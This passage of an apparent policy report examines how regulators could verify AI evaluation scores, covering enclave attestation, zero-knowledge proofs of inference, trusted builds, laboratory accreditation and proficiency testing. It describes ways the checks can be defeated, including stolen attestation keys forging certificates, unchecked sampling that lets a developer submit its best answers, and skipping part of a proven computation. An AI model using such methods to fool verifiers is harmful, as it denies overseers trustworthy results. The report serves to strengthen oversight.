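TEE.fail, published a few weeks later, works on the newer DDR5 memory with equipment that costs under $1,000. Intel's and AMD's chips encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result. By watching for repeated patterns, the researchers recovered secret keys, in some cases including the attestation keys of fully updated machines, according to The Hacker News. They also used stolen keys to bypass Nvidia's GPU protections. A developer with an attestation key could sign any measurements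 it likes, so it could run a different snapshot and still produce a valid certificate for the registered one.

The manufacturers regard such attacks as outside what they promised. Neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue a fix for TEE.fail, according to SC Media. Keysight notes that the threat models for this technology have always excluded physical attacks. Nvidia's stated protections for the H100 do not cover sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*. These exclusions are defensible when a customer rents a server in a distant data centre and mainly fears hackers. They are much harder to defend when a developer, who may want a particular score, runs the test on its own servers, because it then has the physical access that SecurityWeek emphasises TEE.fail requires.

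The obvious remedy is to run the test on a machine that the developer can't touch, at a cloud company or on the regulator's premises. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on hardware from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which certificate to believe, but a flaw in any one of the enclaves could then leak the weights and the questions. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that starts with guards, access controls and wiring inspections. The design keeps confidential data on site and doesn't rely solely on signing keys or tamper-evident seals. Guarding a room seems excessive for one benchmark, but might be reasonable in a data centre that inspectors already visit.

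Ordinary software mistakes can defeat an enclave too. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes two cases from companies that use enclaves to keep customers' prompts private. At Phala, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, an attacker ran malicious code inside the enclave in November 2026 through a serving program for which the company had never set an administrator password. NEAR AI's attestation could still have been accurate, because the weakness was in the published software.

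A measurement's value therefore depends on how well someone has inspected the code it identifies. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software these companies use, and volunteers do most of the checking. One reviewer had flagged NEAR AI's missing password in August but overlooked the steps the attacker later used. More scrutiny may come as larger companies adopt the technology. OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference, and it and Anthropic have both published designs.

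### How a proof of inference works

A developer can prove a run with cryptography instead of relying on a chip's secret key. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like the hash of a file. It then runs the model on a prompt, keeps the intermediate numbers, and computes a proof that the committed weights produce the output from that prompt. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer without having the weights. The proof is called zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing else about the weights. A zkSNARK is a compact zero-knowledge proof that the checker can verify without exchanging messages with the prover.

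Checking can be much cheaper than repeating the work. Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying matrices. Suppose the developer claims that multiplying two matrices *A* and *B*, each with 5,000 rows and columns, gives *C*. Recomputing *C* in the usual way takes 125 billion multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random vector *r* and test whether

*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

This takes only 75 million multiplications. If *C* is wrong, the test can miss the error only through an unlucky choice of *r*. When the arithmetic is modulo a prime *p* and each entry of *r* can take *p* different values, the chance of that is at most 1 in *p*.

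Real systems apply related tests to the committed data, so the checker doesn't need the matrices. The random choices come from hashing the commitments, so the developer can't learn them before committing to the data and fit false numbers to them. In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), *p* is about 2.1 billion, and the system draws its random numbers from a much larger set. The error bound is 2⁻¹⁰³, or about one in 10³¹.

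The proof needs exact whole numbers, but ordinary servers round as they calculate, in an order that can vary. The developer must therefore define a whole-number version of the model, including how it rounds and how it picks tokens. The proof also uses arithmetic modulo *p*, in which totals return to zero when they reach *p*, so someone could cheat by using a sum that is correct modulo *p* but wrong in ordinary arithmetic. Solberg's system therefore also proves that the sums it checks never get large enough to wrap.

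### Proving times since 2024

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way for a developer to prove its model's score on a public set of inputs while keeping the weights private. The paper demonstrated the method on a sample of real models, but the software of the time could not handle large ones. The team included staff from EZKL, a company that makes a tool for such proofs. In a later comparison in *NanoZK* (2026), that tool ran out of memory on a 64-gigabyte machine once a layer's width reached 512, whereas layers in large language models are several thousand numbers wide.

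Early proofs for language models took minutes or more per token. Karvonen and colleagues cite a general-purpose method that needed 2,646 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B. They also cite zkLLM, a 2024 system built for language models, which took 803 seconds to prove one pass through the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Preparing the commitment beforehand took another 986 seconds.

By November 2026, proofs had become possible for models of practical size. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. That model has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100, so a request of 1,024 tokens takes around nine seconds. The only earlier system to prove this model needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according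 to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026).

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the commitment takes 39 minutes to prepare and then covers about 16 million requests. Each proof is about 19 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds. Proving uses about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

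Sable covers smaller models but longer texts. It proved 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. If every attempt in the running example fitted into 4,096 tokens, proving all 2,500 would take under three days, cost an affordable $160 and produce about 350 gigabytes of proofs. For an open model, these proofs would protect the regulator against an evaluator that invented its transcripts.

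Sable is unsuitable for secret weights because its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each proof leaks a little information about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the whole model. Eight runs the size of the example would produce 20,000 proofs.

The start-up Attestable, which launched in August 2026, has built another prototype. The company published a speed of 53 tokens per second for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on one H100, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, but had released nothing that outsiders could use to repeat the measurement.

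### What the proofs leave out

A FlashProve proof applies to the whole-number version of Llama 4 Maverick. Solberg reports that on two sets of text, that version's most probable next token differed from the ordinary model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. For Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, the figure was 13.7%. The effect on test scores can be smaller, and two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of their ordinary versions on general-knowledge and arithmetic tests. Even so, to be able to prove every answer afterwards, a developer has to run the evaluation on the whole-number version from the start instead of on its normal servers, and the report should attribute the score to that version.

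FlashProve also doesn't check how the server picks tokens at random. Under its default policy, a proof checks only one token, the most probable continuation of the text before it. An optional policy checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. Because the random choices aren't checked, a developer taking a test with five trials per task could generate twenty answers and submit the five it liked best. Sable prevents this by deriving the random choices from a number the client supplies.

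The guarantees also depend on software. Anthropic's team proved the protocol's main properties and wrote one of its two checking programs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't promise the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, and that someone has to compare them by hand.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid the whole-number version by committing to what the normal servers compute. The system checks random blocks of that computation and allows for rounding in each one. The default settings are enough to catch a developer that routes whole requests to a cheaper model, but a developer could skip just under half of the computation on every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would multiply the work of proving by about 6.6. So far the proofs are practical only for small models. One for the 0.6-billion-parameter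 Qwen3 took 450 seconds.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a far faster method. The server commits to all the intermediate numbers in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals those along a path through the network. It must also reveal the weights on that path, so the method would suit open models better than secret ones.

### Cost, scale and agent tests

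| | Secure hardware | Cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator must trust | The chip maker, the machine's physical security and the loaded software | The mathematics, standard assumptions about hash functions and the checking software |
| Cost compared with ordinary GPU use | About 48 times in the 2025 prototype; perhaps 5 times with GPU enclaves | 72 to 94 times for FlashProve; 41 to 50 times for Sable, which doesn't hide the weights |
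| Largest model in the demonstrations described here | 8 billion parameters, for a complete evaluation | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active per token |
| Secrets | Hides the weights from the evaluator and the questions from the developer | Can hide the weights, but the developer sees the questions |
| Tool-using agents | Only if the certificate also covers the scaffold and tools | Tool calls in Song's design, but not the truth of what the tools return |
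| A model spread over several machines | Every machine needs an attestation, and the links between them need protection | No obstacle in principle, since the proof concerns the computation and not its location |

Secure hardware looks like the better choice when the test questions are secret, provided that someone other than the developer controls the machine. It may also be starting to handle larger models. Miller links to a NEAR AI configuration file whose name suggests a model spread over four GPUs inside an enclave. But a regulator can't count on every developer having suitable chips. Song points out that this kind of attestation doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

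The developer could reduce the computing needed for cryptographic proofs by proving only the 60 attempts that the regulator picks at random after receiving the sealed transcripts. At FlashProve's overhead, that would take roughly 2 times the computing of the original 2,500 attempts, instead of 72 to 94 times. The developer would still have to use the whole-number version for all 2,500, since it wouldn't know which ones the regulator would pick.

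Proofs cannot yet cover long agent tests. FlashProve's published figures are for 1,024 tokens at a time and Sable's go up to 16,384, while AISI allowed Mythos Preview 100 million tokens for each attempt on its cyber ranges. A proof of the model's computation also doesn't establish that the output from its tools was accurate. If a faulty test environment falsely reported that the model had broken into a server, a proof could still confirm that the model's weights produced its response to that message. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and AI companies to fund research on such methods, and the leading developers to try them with auditors before anyone depends on them.

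### Valid proofs of weak tests

Neither method shows that the evaluator elicited the model's best performance. In the Attestable Audits prototype, the model scored 51.4% on MMLU when answers the scoring program couldn't read were counted as wrong, and 57.4% when they were excluded, so the program must have failed to read about one answer in ten. The enclave would have signed either score. Its certificate identifies the test code, but to judge whether the prompt was good enough, a regulator has to read that code or ask someone competent to do so.

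### The voting-machine precedent

A certificate for an evaluation also doesn't show that customers later get the same weights. American election officials deal with a similar problem through the "trusted build". After testing a voting system's source code, a laboratory sets up a clean computer under its own control and hashes the tools and the code. It then compiles the code into the programs the machines will run, hashes those programs, and makes the installation disks. A copy of the software goes to an approved repository. Officials can later hash the programs on a machine in a county warehouse and compare the results with the laboratory's hashes.

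The comparison is reliable only if the tool that makes it is reliable. In 2020 an examiner for the state of Texas reported that a checking script from ES&S, a large manufacturer of voting machines, could report a match even when a file it needed was missing. Physical custody also matters. In 2021 a county clerk in Mesa County, Colorado, let an unauthorised person into a trusted-build update, and copies of the voting system's hard drives later appeared online. Colorado barred the county from using the equipment because officials could no longer verify its chain of custody.

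An AI developer could follow a similar procedure. A witness could watch it convert the tested checkpoint for its servers and record the new hashes, and an inspector could later compare those hashes with the hashes of the files on the live servers.

Attestable Audits automates the last comparison. When a customer connects, the enclave hashes the weights it has loaded and stops if they differ from the audited ones. Each reply can carry a certificate that links it to the audit result. Cryptographic proofs could do the same without secure hardware, but proving every reply would hardly be practical. Using FlashProve to prove one reply in a thousand, chosen at random after the server has answered, would add about 7% to 9% to a developer's computing bill.

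AI services are harder to check than voting machines for two reasons. County officials have physical possession of the voting machines, whereas an AI developer controls its own servers and decides when an inspector may see them. Voting software also rarely changes, and a modified version generally needs new approval. AI companies change their prompts and serving software far more often, so a regulator would have to decide which changes need a new test and which need only a new hash.

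## How laboratory accreditation works and what it would cover for AI

Hashes and proofs can tie a score to a set of weights, but someone still has to judge whether the laboratory chose sensible prompts and counted the answers correctly, and an evaluator's clients often can't. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that outsiders cannot tell which companies are equipped for the work, and that he would build accreditation first. In older fields, an accreditation body assesses laboratories under the standard ISO/IEC 17025. The standard applies to laboratories that test anything from medicines to concrete, so it contains nothing specific to AI.

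### From application to suspension

A laboratory first decides which tests it wants an accreditation body to assess. The resulting scope can be very detailed. CNAS's *ISO/IEC 17025 认可证书* (2026), a certificate that China's national accreditation body issued to a drug-testing institute in Shanghai, lists tests over 296 pages. Each entry names an object, a property and a dated method, such as medicines, weight variation and a chapter of the 2025 Chinese Pharmacopoeia. An AI evaluator's first entry might name language models accessed over the internet, the share of programming tasks solved, and version 3 of the evaluator's own method.

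The laboratory then applies and submits its documents, which include training records, an internal audit and sample test reports, according to Compliance Gate's *ISO 17025 Accreditation for Product Testing Labs*. IAS's *Testing Laboratories* describes the next step at one American accreditation body, which reviews the documents and picks assessors who know the field. Assessors may be hard to find for AI, because many of the people who could judge a test of hacking ability work for a developer or for one of the applicant's competitors.

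During the visit, assessors interview staff and watch them carry out tests. They might ask the AI evaluator to run 20 of its 500 tasks on an open model, then explain each failure. They also trace the figures in a finished report back to the original records.

*NVLAP On-Site Assessment Report* (Hoolihan and Freeman, 2007) records a visit of this kind to Ciber, a company that tested voting software. NVLAP is the US government's laboratory accreditation programme. The two assessors spent four days at Ciber and filled in a form with a box for each clause of the standard. Most boxes contain a line or two, often just a reference to a paragraph in Ciber's manual. The much longer entry on test methods records that Ciber had partial drafts of fewer than ten test cases, no test methods for security, and no procedure for documenting that a method worked.

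A failure to meet a clause is called a "nonconformity", and Ciber had 30 days to respond to each one. NVLAP expects an accredited laboratory to fix anything that affects test results within the 30 days, but may accept a plan and schedule for fixing faults in record-keeping. NVLAP makes the final decision and can change the assessors' findings.

Accreditation bodies re-inspect laboratories periodically after accrediting them. KOLAS, the Korean body, inspects medical laboratories within a year of their first accreditation and at least every 18 months after that, according to Asia Economy's *GCCL Reaccredited for Regular Inspection of Medical Testing Institution International Standard 'ISO15189'*. A body can also suspend a laboratory or withdraw its accreditation. ANAB, another American accreditation body, gave the District of Columbia's forensic laboratory seven days to tell its customers about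 a suspension, and 30 days before withdrawal took effect (Sale, 2021, *Immediate Suspension of the Department of Forensic Sciences' ANAB Accreditation*). A regulator should check for suspensions before relying on a report. KOLAS's public register, *Suspension and withdrawal*, had 19 entries in 2026, and the first few were voluntary.

### What an assessor would ask an AI evaluator to show

ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to keep identifying threats to its impartiality and to show how it removes or reduces them. An AI evaluator that earns 70% of its income from one developer could still qualify, but the assessor would want to see the contract, the staff's shareholdings and the rule on who can delay a report. The best evidence of impartiality would probably be a past result that the evaluator published even though the developer disliked it.

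The clause on methods would be the hardest to satisfy. A laboratory that uses a published standard method only has to verify that it can use it properly. If it designs or modifies a method, it has to validate the method by producing evidence that it suits its intended use. AI evaluators mostly design their own methods. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that in every engagement she has to help the client define what "good" means.

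To validate the 500-task test, the evaluator could have people solve every task, feed the scoring program deliberately wrong answers, and mark a few hundred transcripts by hand to measure the program's error rate. These checks should catch the kind of faulty scoring that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. They would support a claim that the model solved 62% of these programming tasks. If the evaluator instead claims that its test shows whether a model could help someone break into a company, it has to validate that use, and there is no agreed way to do that. An evaluator can therefore make validation easier by claiming less, though the result may then be of little use to the regulator.

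The clause on test items requires the laboratory to identify each item unambiguously and record anything unusual about its condition on arrival. If the laboratory doubts that an item is suitable, it must consult the customer before testing. Hoolihan and Freeman approved Ciber's procedures in three words. An AI evaluator without the model's weights never receives the item, but it could show the assessor its receipt for access, the developer's signed statement about the snapshot, and the baseline answers it collected. The assessor should also ask what staff do if the answers change halfway through a run.

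Technical records must include enough detail for someone to repeat the test under conditions close to the original, and corrections must leave the first entry readable. A complete custody record would mostly meet these requirements. An assessor might pick one test attempt and ask for the transcript, the instructions given to the grader and the name of anyone who overrode the verdict.

The laboratory also has to estimate the uncertainty of its results. For a score of 62% on 500 tasks, the choice of tasks contributes a standard uncertainty of up to 2.2 percentage points. Suppose two of the evaluator's teams set up the test separately on several models and find that differences in setup contribute a standard uncertainty of 2 points. The combined uncertainty is √(2.2² + 2²), or about 3 points. Laboratories usually report double this figure, so the result would be 62% ± 6. Few AI evaluators seem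 to include the setup in their uncertainty, although it can matter as much as the choice of tasks.

In physical testing, a laboratory also links its instruments to national measurement standards through a series of calibrations. Hoolihan and Freeman judged this requirement "not applicable in the classical sense" to voting software. Assessors would probably conclude the same about an AI test, because no national institute keeps a reference value for the number of tasks a model solves.

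Laboratories must also keep checking that their results remain valid. Chemists do this by repeatedly measuring a sample of known content. An AI evaluator could run the 500 tasks on the same open model every month, on its own machines. A three-point shift in the score would be hard to explain by chance and would suggest that the scaffold, the grader or the machines had changed. Laboratories are also expected to take part in proficiency tests, in which several laboratories test the same item, where suitable ones exist.

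Finally, the report must identify the item tested, the method, the dates and any departures from the method. It must also mark any information the customer supplied, and include a disclaimer if that information could affect the result. When an AI developer is the customer, an accredited report could state that the evaluator measured 62% on the interface it was given, and separately that the developer identified the model behind it. Accreditation wouldn't prove that the developer identified the model correctly, but readers would know that the claim came from the developer.

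### Recognition abroad, and two other standards

Accreditation bodies assess one another against ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, under an arrangement run by the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC). Those that pass agree to treat one another's accreditations as equivalent to their own, and more than a hundred had signed the arrangement by 2024. A British regulator could therefore accept a Korean laboratory's report without sending its own assessors.

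The arrangement doesn't require a regulator to accept anything or make methods uniform. Two evaluators with different scaffolds might report scores of 62% and 54% for the same model, even if both are working within their accredited scopes.

Some of the work that regulators want from AI evaluators isn't testing in the sense of ISO/IEC 17025. *Testing (excluding medical examinations)*, from the French accreditation body Cofrac, lists separate standards for other activities. The inspection standard, ISO/IEC 17020, covers examining an object, process or installation and using professional judgement to decide whether it meets requirements. It would suit a visit to a developer's data centre to compare weight files with registered hashes, or a review of the developer's safeguards.

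ISO/IEC 17065 is for organisations that certify products. A certifier obtains test results, often from an accredited laboratory, and compares them with a pass mark. Someone who didn't carry out the evaluation then decides whether to grant the certificate. Many schemes also require later checks on the product as sold. This standard would fit if a law required a model to refuse a certain share of dangerous requests on a named test. Until a regulator sets such a pass mark, ISO/IEC 17025 is the better fit for the 62% figure.

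### What is accredited in AI today

Most accreditation activity in AI concerns ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how a company manages its AI work. A certifier checks whether the company has suitable policies, assigns responsibilities and assesses risks, and an accreditation body checks the certifier. The Australian and New Zealand accreditation body accredited Intertek (2025) in July 2025. In September, Britain's national accreditation body, UKAS, was close to finishing its assessment of seven certifiers, and twelve more were applying. BSI (2025) announced in November that it was the first certifier UKAS had accredited. It already had accreditation from the Dutch body.

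An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate contains no test score, and a developer could hold one and still give an evaluator the wrong model snapshot. IAS draws a similar distinction between laboratory accreditation and ISO 9001, the general quality-management standard, because only accreditation assesses technical competence to perform particular tests.

| Document | Subject | Status | Bearing on a reported score |
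|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages its AI work | In use | None |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Requirements for bodies that certify companies to 42001 | Published | None |
| ISO/IEC 42007 | Guidance for designing AI certification schemes | Due in late 2027 | Indirect |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Overview of how to test AI systems | Published in November 2025 | General procedures |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Quality of systems that generate text from prompts | Part of the same series | Includes benchmark testing |
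| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Performance of machine-learning classifiers | In the scope of at least one Korean laboratory | Covers the scoring of classifiers |

The date for ISO/IEC 42007 comes from the German accreditation body, DAkkS, which is helping to write the standard. DAkkS reported that the text was moving to the committee-draft stage, when countries send comments. The Korean research institute ETRI describes the parts of the 42119 series on red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and text generation. Asia Economy's *ETRI Establishes International Standard for 'AI Testing'* reports that Part 2 defines testing procedures and methods. Part 8 looks most useful for language models. If it is precise enough, an evaluator could name it in its accreditation scope and would only have to verify that method rather than validate its own.

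There seems to be no clear case yet of a national body accrediting a laboratory to test the capabilities or safety of language models. Korea has come closest, where an accredited laboratory at Dong-Eui University in Busan added TS 4213 to its scope, according to Asia Economy's *Dong-Eui University Busan IT Convergence Components Research Institute Expands AI Sector*. TS 4213 covers classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, for example by deciding whether a photograph shows a faulty part. Scoring a classifier is much simpler than scoring an agent that works for hours on a computer network.

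In February 2026, KOLAS accredited AIWORKX, a company that checks the quality of AI systems, for four years. The public register lists the company only under "Electrical Testing", which apparently includes software, so it is unclear whether the accreditation covers language models. Yun (2026) reported that the telecoms company KT received a certificate for one of its language models. The certificate covers governance and trustworthiness, but it comes from a Korean industry association's private scheme and isn't an accredited test result.

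In the United States, IAS accredits laboratories for cybersecurity and many other kinds of testing, including cannabis and lead, but its published list has no AI programme. The cybersecurity laboratories it accredits do penetration testing, in which they try to break into a system with its owner's permission. An evaluator that tests models' hacking skills could probably reuse some of that experience.

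### Ciber and the voting machines

An association of state election officials accredited the laboratories that tested American voting systems until the federal Election Assistance Commission took over. The commission was supposed to rely on NIST's recommendations, but NIST was unlikely to have any ready before the end of 2006, so the commission set up a faster interim programme (Hancock, 2007, *Testimony Before the U.S. Election Assistance Commission*).

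One applicant, Ciber, had already tested most of the country's electronic voting systems, according to *U.S. Bars Lab From Testing Electronic Voting* (Drew, 2007). Ciber tested the software that combined results, and its partner, Wyle, tested the machines voters used. In July 2006 the commission's assessor spent six days with the two laboratories in Huntsville, Alabama.

In *Interim Accreditation Independent Test Authorities (ITA) Assessment Report*, Freeman (2006) found that Ciber wasn't following the quality procedures it had written the year before. It had no standard test methods. Its staff used tests the manufacturer had developed or wrote new ones for each product, and its reports had too little detail for a reader to tell whether the testing was complete. When Freeman compared the two laboratories' reports, he found tests that neither had done because each expected the other to do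 them.

These findings show that the earlier scheme had accredited a laboratory whose reports couldn't settle whether any voting machine had miscounted, but not that any machine did. The same gap could easily arise between two AI evaluators if, for example, one tests a model without its safeguards and assumes that the other has tested the safeguards.

The public didn't hear about Ciber's problems for more than five months, and by then Americans had voted in the November 2006 elections. In January 2007, New York halted the voting machine testing that Ciber was doing under a $3 million contract. The commission was still declining to release its audit, according to Computerwoche's *New York halts e-voting machine testing*.

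Ciber, meanwhile, had been trying to fix the faults. A second assessment in December 2006 found significant improvements but some remaining nonconformities, several of which Ciber answered with "TBD". In May 2007 Wyle announced that it had hired two former Ciber employees, including the man who had run Ciber's voting laboratory, and in June the commission ended Ciber's application because Ciber hadn't reported the change in key staff (Wilkey, 2007, *Approval to Terminate the Review of CIBER's application*).

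Ciber then went through the full NIST process, including a visit in December 2007. The Election Assistance Commission accredited it in October 2008 and planned to observe its testing on site, according to the commission's *Commission Accredits Fifth Voting System Test Lab* (2008). Many AI evaluators are small teams, and developers recruit from them, so an accreditation that depends on two people's skills may be worth very little a month after they leave.

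### The District of Columbia's forensic laboratory

Ciber's assessor found serious faults in less than a week, but in Washington, accredited work went wrong for years despite regular visits. The city's forensic laboratory opened in October 2012 and gained accreditation a year later for DNA, fingerprints and firearms, later adding chemistry and digital evidence.

In 2014 an expert hired by prosecutors, the laboratory's largest customer, questioned how it interpreted samples containing DNA from several people. ANAB audited the DNA unit in April 2015, found eight major nonconformities and suspended the unit for ten months. SNA International's *DC Department of Forensic Sciences Laboratory Assessment Report* (2021) points out that the investigation didn't look for similar faults in the laboratory's other units.

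In the firearms case, two cartridge cases came from different guns, but five of the laboratory's examiners wrongly concluded that they came from the same one. Two examiners got it right. Managers gave ANAB the answer "inconclusive", apparently as a middle ground. An examiner who had found a match was reportedly told to change his conclusion. SNA International calls this a major nonconformity with the impartiality clause.

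ANAB's assessors visited the firearms unit in July 2020. They assessed the whole laboratory again in August, and ANAB issued an updated scope of accreditation on 1 October. Experts working for the prosecutors then re-examined the evidence and reported in March 2021 that the laboratory's answer was wrong. Two weeks later, ANAB suspended the laboratory, citing credible evidence that it had deliberately concealed information from assessors. According to Sale's letter, ISO/IEC 17011 requires an accreditation body to begin withdrawal in such a case, and ANAB must follow that standard to keep its international recognition. ANAB withdrew accreditation from all five units in May, and the laboratory stopped its forensic casework.

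SNA International's thirteen specialists then spent almost four months on a review and found 33 areas of nonconformity. Ten were in the digital evidence unit, which had been accredited since November 2018. The unit's procedures weren't based on validated methods, and it had no records to show that staff had completed required training. The reviewers had far more time than ordinary assessors and knew that something had gone wrong, but a routine visit is meant to find faults like missing training records.

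Other evidence never reached the assessors. In November 2012, outside specialists tested eleven fingerprint examiners who were moving to the new laboratory, and only two passed. SNA International found no sign that the laboratory had acted on the results or kept the letter reporting them. In 2019 and 2020, the scope of accreditation also wrongly listed toolmark examination, although the firearms unit compared only ammunition.

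In both the DNA and firearms cases, the decisive evidence came from a customer who could hire experts to re-examine the laboratory's work. An AI regulator would need a comparable power to order a retest of the stored snapshot. These cases are well documented because accreditation failed publicly, so they can't show how often accredited laboratories fail.

Accreditation did force the city to stop and repair the work. SNA International thought the biology and chemistry units could make their corrections within weeks, but ANAB issued the laboratory's new certificate, *Certificate of Accreditation* (2023), more than two and a half years after the withdrawal. The fingerprint unit waited until January 2025 for reaccreditation, according to the DC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Bowser Announces Reaccreditation of DC Department of Forensic Sciences* (2025).

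### Fast methods and flexible scopes

One objection is that AI tests go out of date faster than a laboratory can revise its scope. The Washington laboratory took about five months to add chemistry to its scope, from the first document review to the new certificate, and about six to add digital evidence. AI developers release models more often than that. A four-year certificate issued in 2024 for SWE-bench Verified would still have been valid when OpenAI stopped supporting the test.

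Accreditation bodies can grant a laboratory a flexible scope, which sets a boundary rather than listing every method. The laboratory may add or change methods within that boundary without waiting for approval. Assessors examine the laboratory's procedure for developing and validating methods, and the laboratory keeps a current list of the methods it has added. At the next visit, the assessors check some of those additions.

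For an AI evaluator, the boundary might be "programming tasks that a language model attempts in an isolated environment and that are scored automatically". The evaluator could replace leaked tasks, give the model a new tool or raise the token budget, as long as it validated the change. A trial of whether a model helps novices with laboratory biology would fall outside the boundary and need a separate assessment.

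This seems to work well for tests that count solved tasks, because the evaluator can use the same validation steps for each new set. It works much less well for a test of whether a model hides its abilities, since an assessor can't approve a validation procedure that nobody knows how to write. Ciber's case also shows the danger of too much flexibility, because it wrote new tests for each product and had no common method for judging them.

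Assessments may also be too infrequent. If assessors visit every 18 months and an evaluator adds a method each month, 18 methods could be in use without outside review by the next visit. The accreditation body could reduce this risk by requiring the evaluator to submit each method's validation file before reporting results from it, and by checking a few files at random.

Some authorities prefer fixed lists of tests. In April 2026 China's market regulator limited its official laboratory qualification to tests on a national list (市场监管总局, 2026). Laboratories qualified for other tests will lose that qualification when their certificates expire. This system is separate from accreditation by CNAS. A fixed list makes it easier to tell what a certificate covers, but officials would have to add a new AI test to the list before laboratories could qualify for it.

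### The cost to small evaluators

Staff time probably costs a laboratory more than accreditation fees do. Its staff have to write procedures, complete training, carry out internal audits and respond to findings. If one person at a ten-person evaluator manages quality full-time, a tenth of its staff isn't running tests. Ciber's voting laboratory was a small branch office, and its director told Freeman that the parent company didn't allow enough staff time for quality management. More than two years passed between Freeman's first visit and Ciber's accreditation.

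University groups and small non-profit organisations can't spread these costs over many clients the way large testing companies can, yet some of them may understand frontier models better than those companies do. If a regulator accepted only accredited results from the start, it might lose some of its best evaluators and end up with well-organised ones that know less about AI.

Cheap and hurried accreditation can skip required checks. The US Department of Defense uses outside assessors to check its contractors' cybersecurity, and a separate body authorises those assessors. Auditors reviewed 11 assessors and found that the body had authorised two that hadn't signed required agreements, according to Mondaq's *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks*. It had authorised four without confirming that their quality-control leads held the required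 certifications.

A regulator could start by requiring accreditation only for results that trigger a legal decision, and only for tests with a workable validation method. Researchers could still publish other results without it. Small teams could also write tasks for an accredited laboratory to run, since ISO/IEC 17025 allows a laboratory to use outside suppliers if it checks their work. The contract would have to state who tests what, so that no testing is missed, as happened between Ciber and Wyle.

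## Proficiency testing of evaluators

Assessors who accredit a laboratory mostly examine how it works, but a laboratory can follow good procedures and still produce results that are consistently too high. Proficiency testing checks the results themselves. An organiser sends the same item to several laboratories and compares each result with a reference value, known as the assigned value. *The International Harmonized Protocol for the proficiency testing of analytical chemistry laboratories* (Thompson, Ellison and Wood, 2006) warns that a laboratory with no outside check could make serious errors for a long time without noticing. Chemistry, hospital and crime laboratories take these tests, often because their accreditation depends on it. AI evaluators don't seem to have an equivalent yet, although several experiments since 2024 include parts of one.

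### A round from start to finish

ISO/IEC 17043 (ISO/IEC, 2023) lists the organiser's duties, and ISO 13528 (ISO, 2022) gives the statistical methods. The organiser first writes a plan covering the test items, deadlines, scoring and measures against collusion and invented results. It may hire a contractor to make the items, but it must design the scheme, judge the results and authorise the report itself.

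The organiser then prepares the items and checks that they are alike and will stay stable until the deadline. A chemist might mix a large batch of flour with a known amount of a toxin, divide it into packets and test some of them. Bullets are harder to make alike. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) describes a 2023 firearms test for which one laboratory bought two sets of bullets fired from the same guns. Only one set had marks clear enough for a firm conclusion.

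Identical copies of a model's weights may behave differently once evaluators serve them, as Kimi K2 did on different hosts, so the organiser has to decide what to test. If it sends out the weight files, the results will also reflect any faults in the evaluators' servers. If it runs the model itself and gives every evaluator the same interface, the results will depend mainly on the evaluators' prompts, scaffolds and scoring. ISO/IEC 17043 also allows the test item to be a set of data, so the organiser could hand out 2,500 finished transcripts and test only the scoring.

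Thompson and colleagues list six ways to fix the assigned value. Each has a rough counterpart in AI.

| Source of the assigned value | Possible AI version | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One reference laboratory | A government institute runs the tasks many times | Any error in its scaffold becomes the standard |
| A certified reference material | A published model with an established score | Participants may recognise the model and look up the score |
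| Comparison with certified materials | The organiser tests a new model alongside established ones | The models may respond differently to the same prompt |
| Agreement among expert laboratories | A few experienced evaluators test the model before the round | There are few experts, and they may use the same software |
| Formulation: adding a known amount of a substance | The organiser trains a known property into a model | Training doesn't add an exact amount |
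| Agreement among the participants | The organiser takes the middle of the submitted results | An error that most participants share moves the value |

ISO 13528 generally favours values that don't depend on the participants' own results.

The organiser sends out the items with instructions and keeps the assigned value secret until the deadline. Participants should use their ordinary methods. Under Thompson and colleagues' protocol, they can't correct or withdraw a result after submitting it. An evaluator that measured 62% but mistakenly reported 26% would fail, because the test covers reporting as well as measurement.

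Each participant then receives its score and a report that shows everyone's results under code names. Code names may not hide participants' identities well in a field as small as AI evaluation. A regulator that wanted to use the scores would need participants to waive confidentiality. A participant with a poor score looks for the cause, and the organiser reviews the round for its own mistakes.

### Ten evaluators and one frozen model

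Suppose ten evaluators run the 500-task test on one frozen model, and the organiser has assigned it a score of 62%. The usual measure of performance is the z-score:

z = (x − assigned value) / σ

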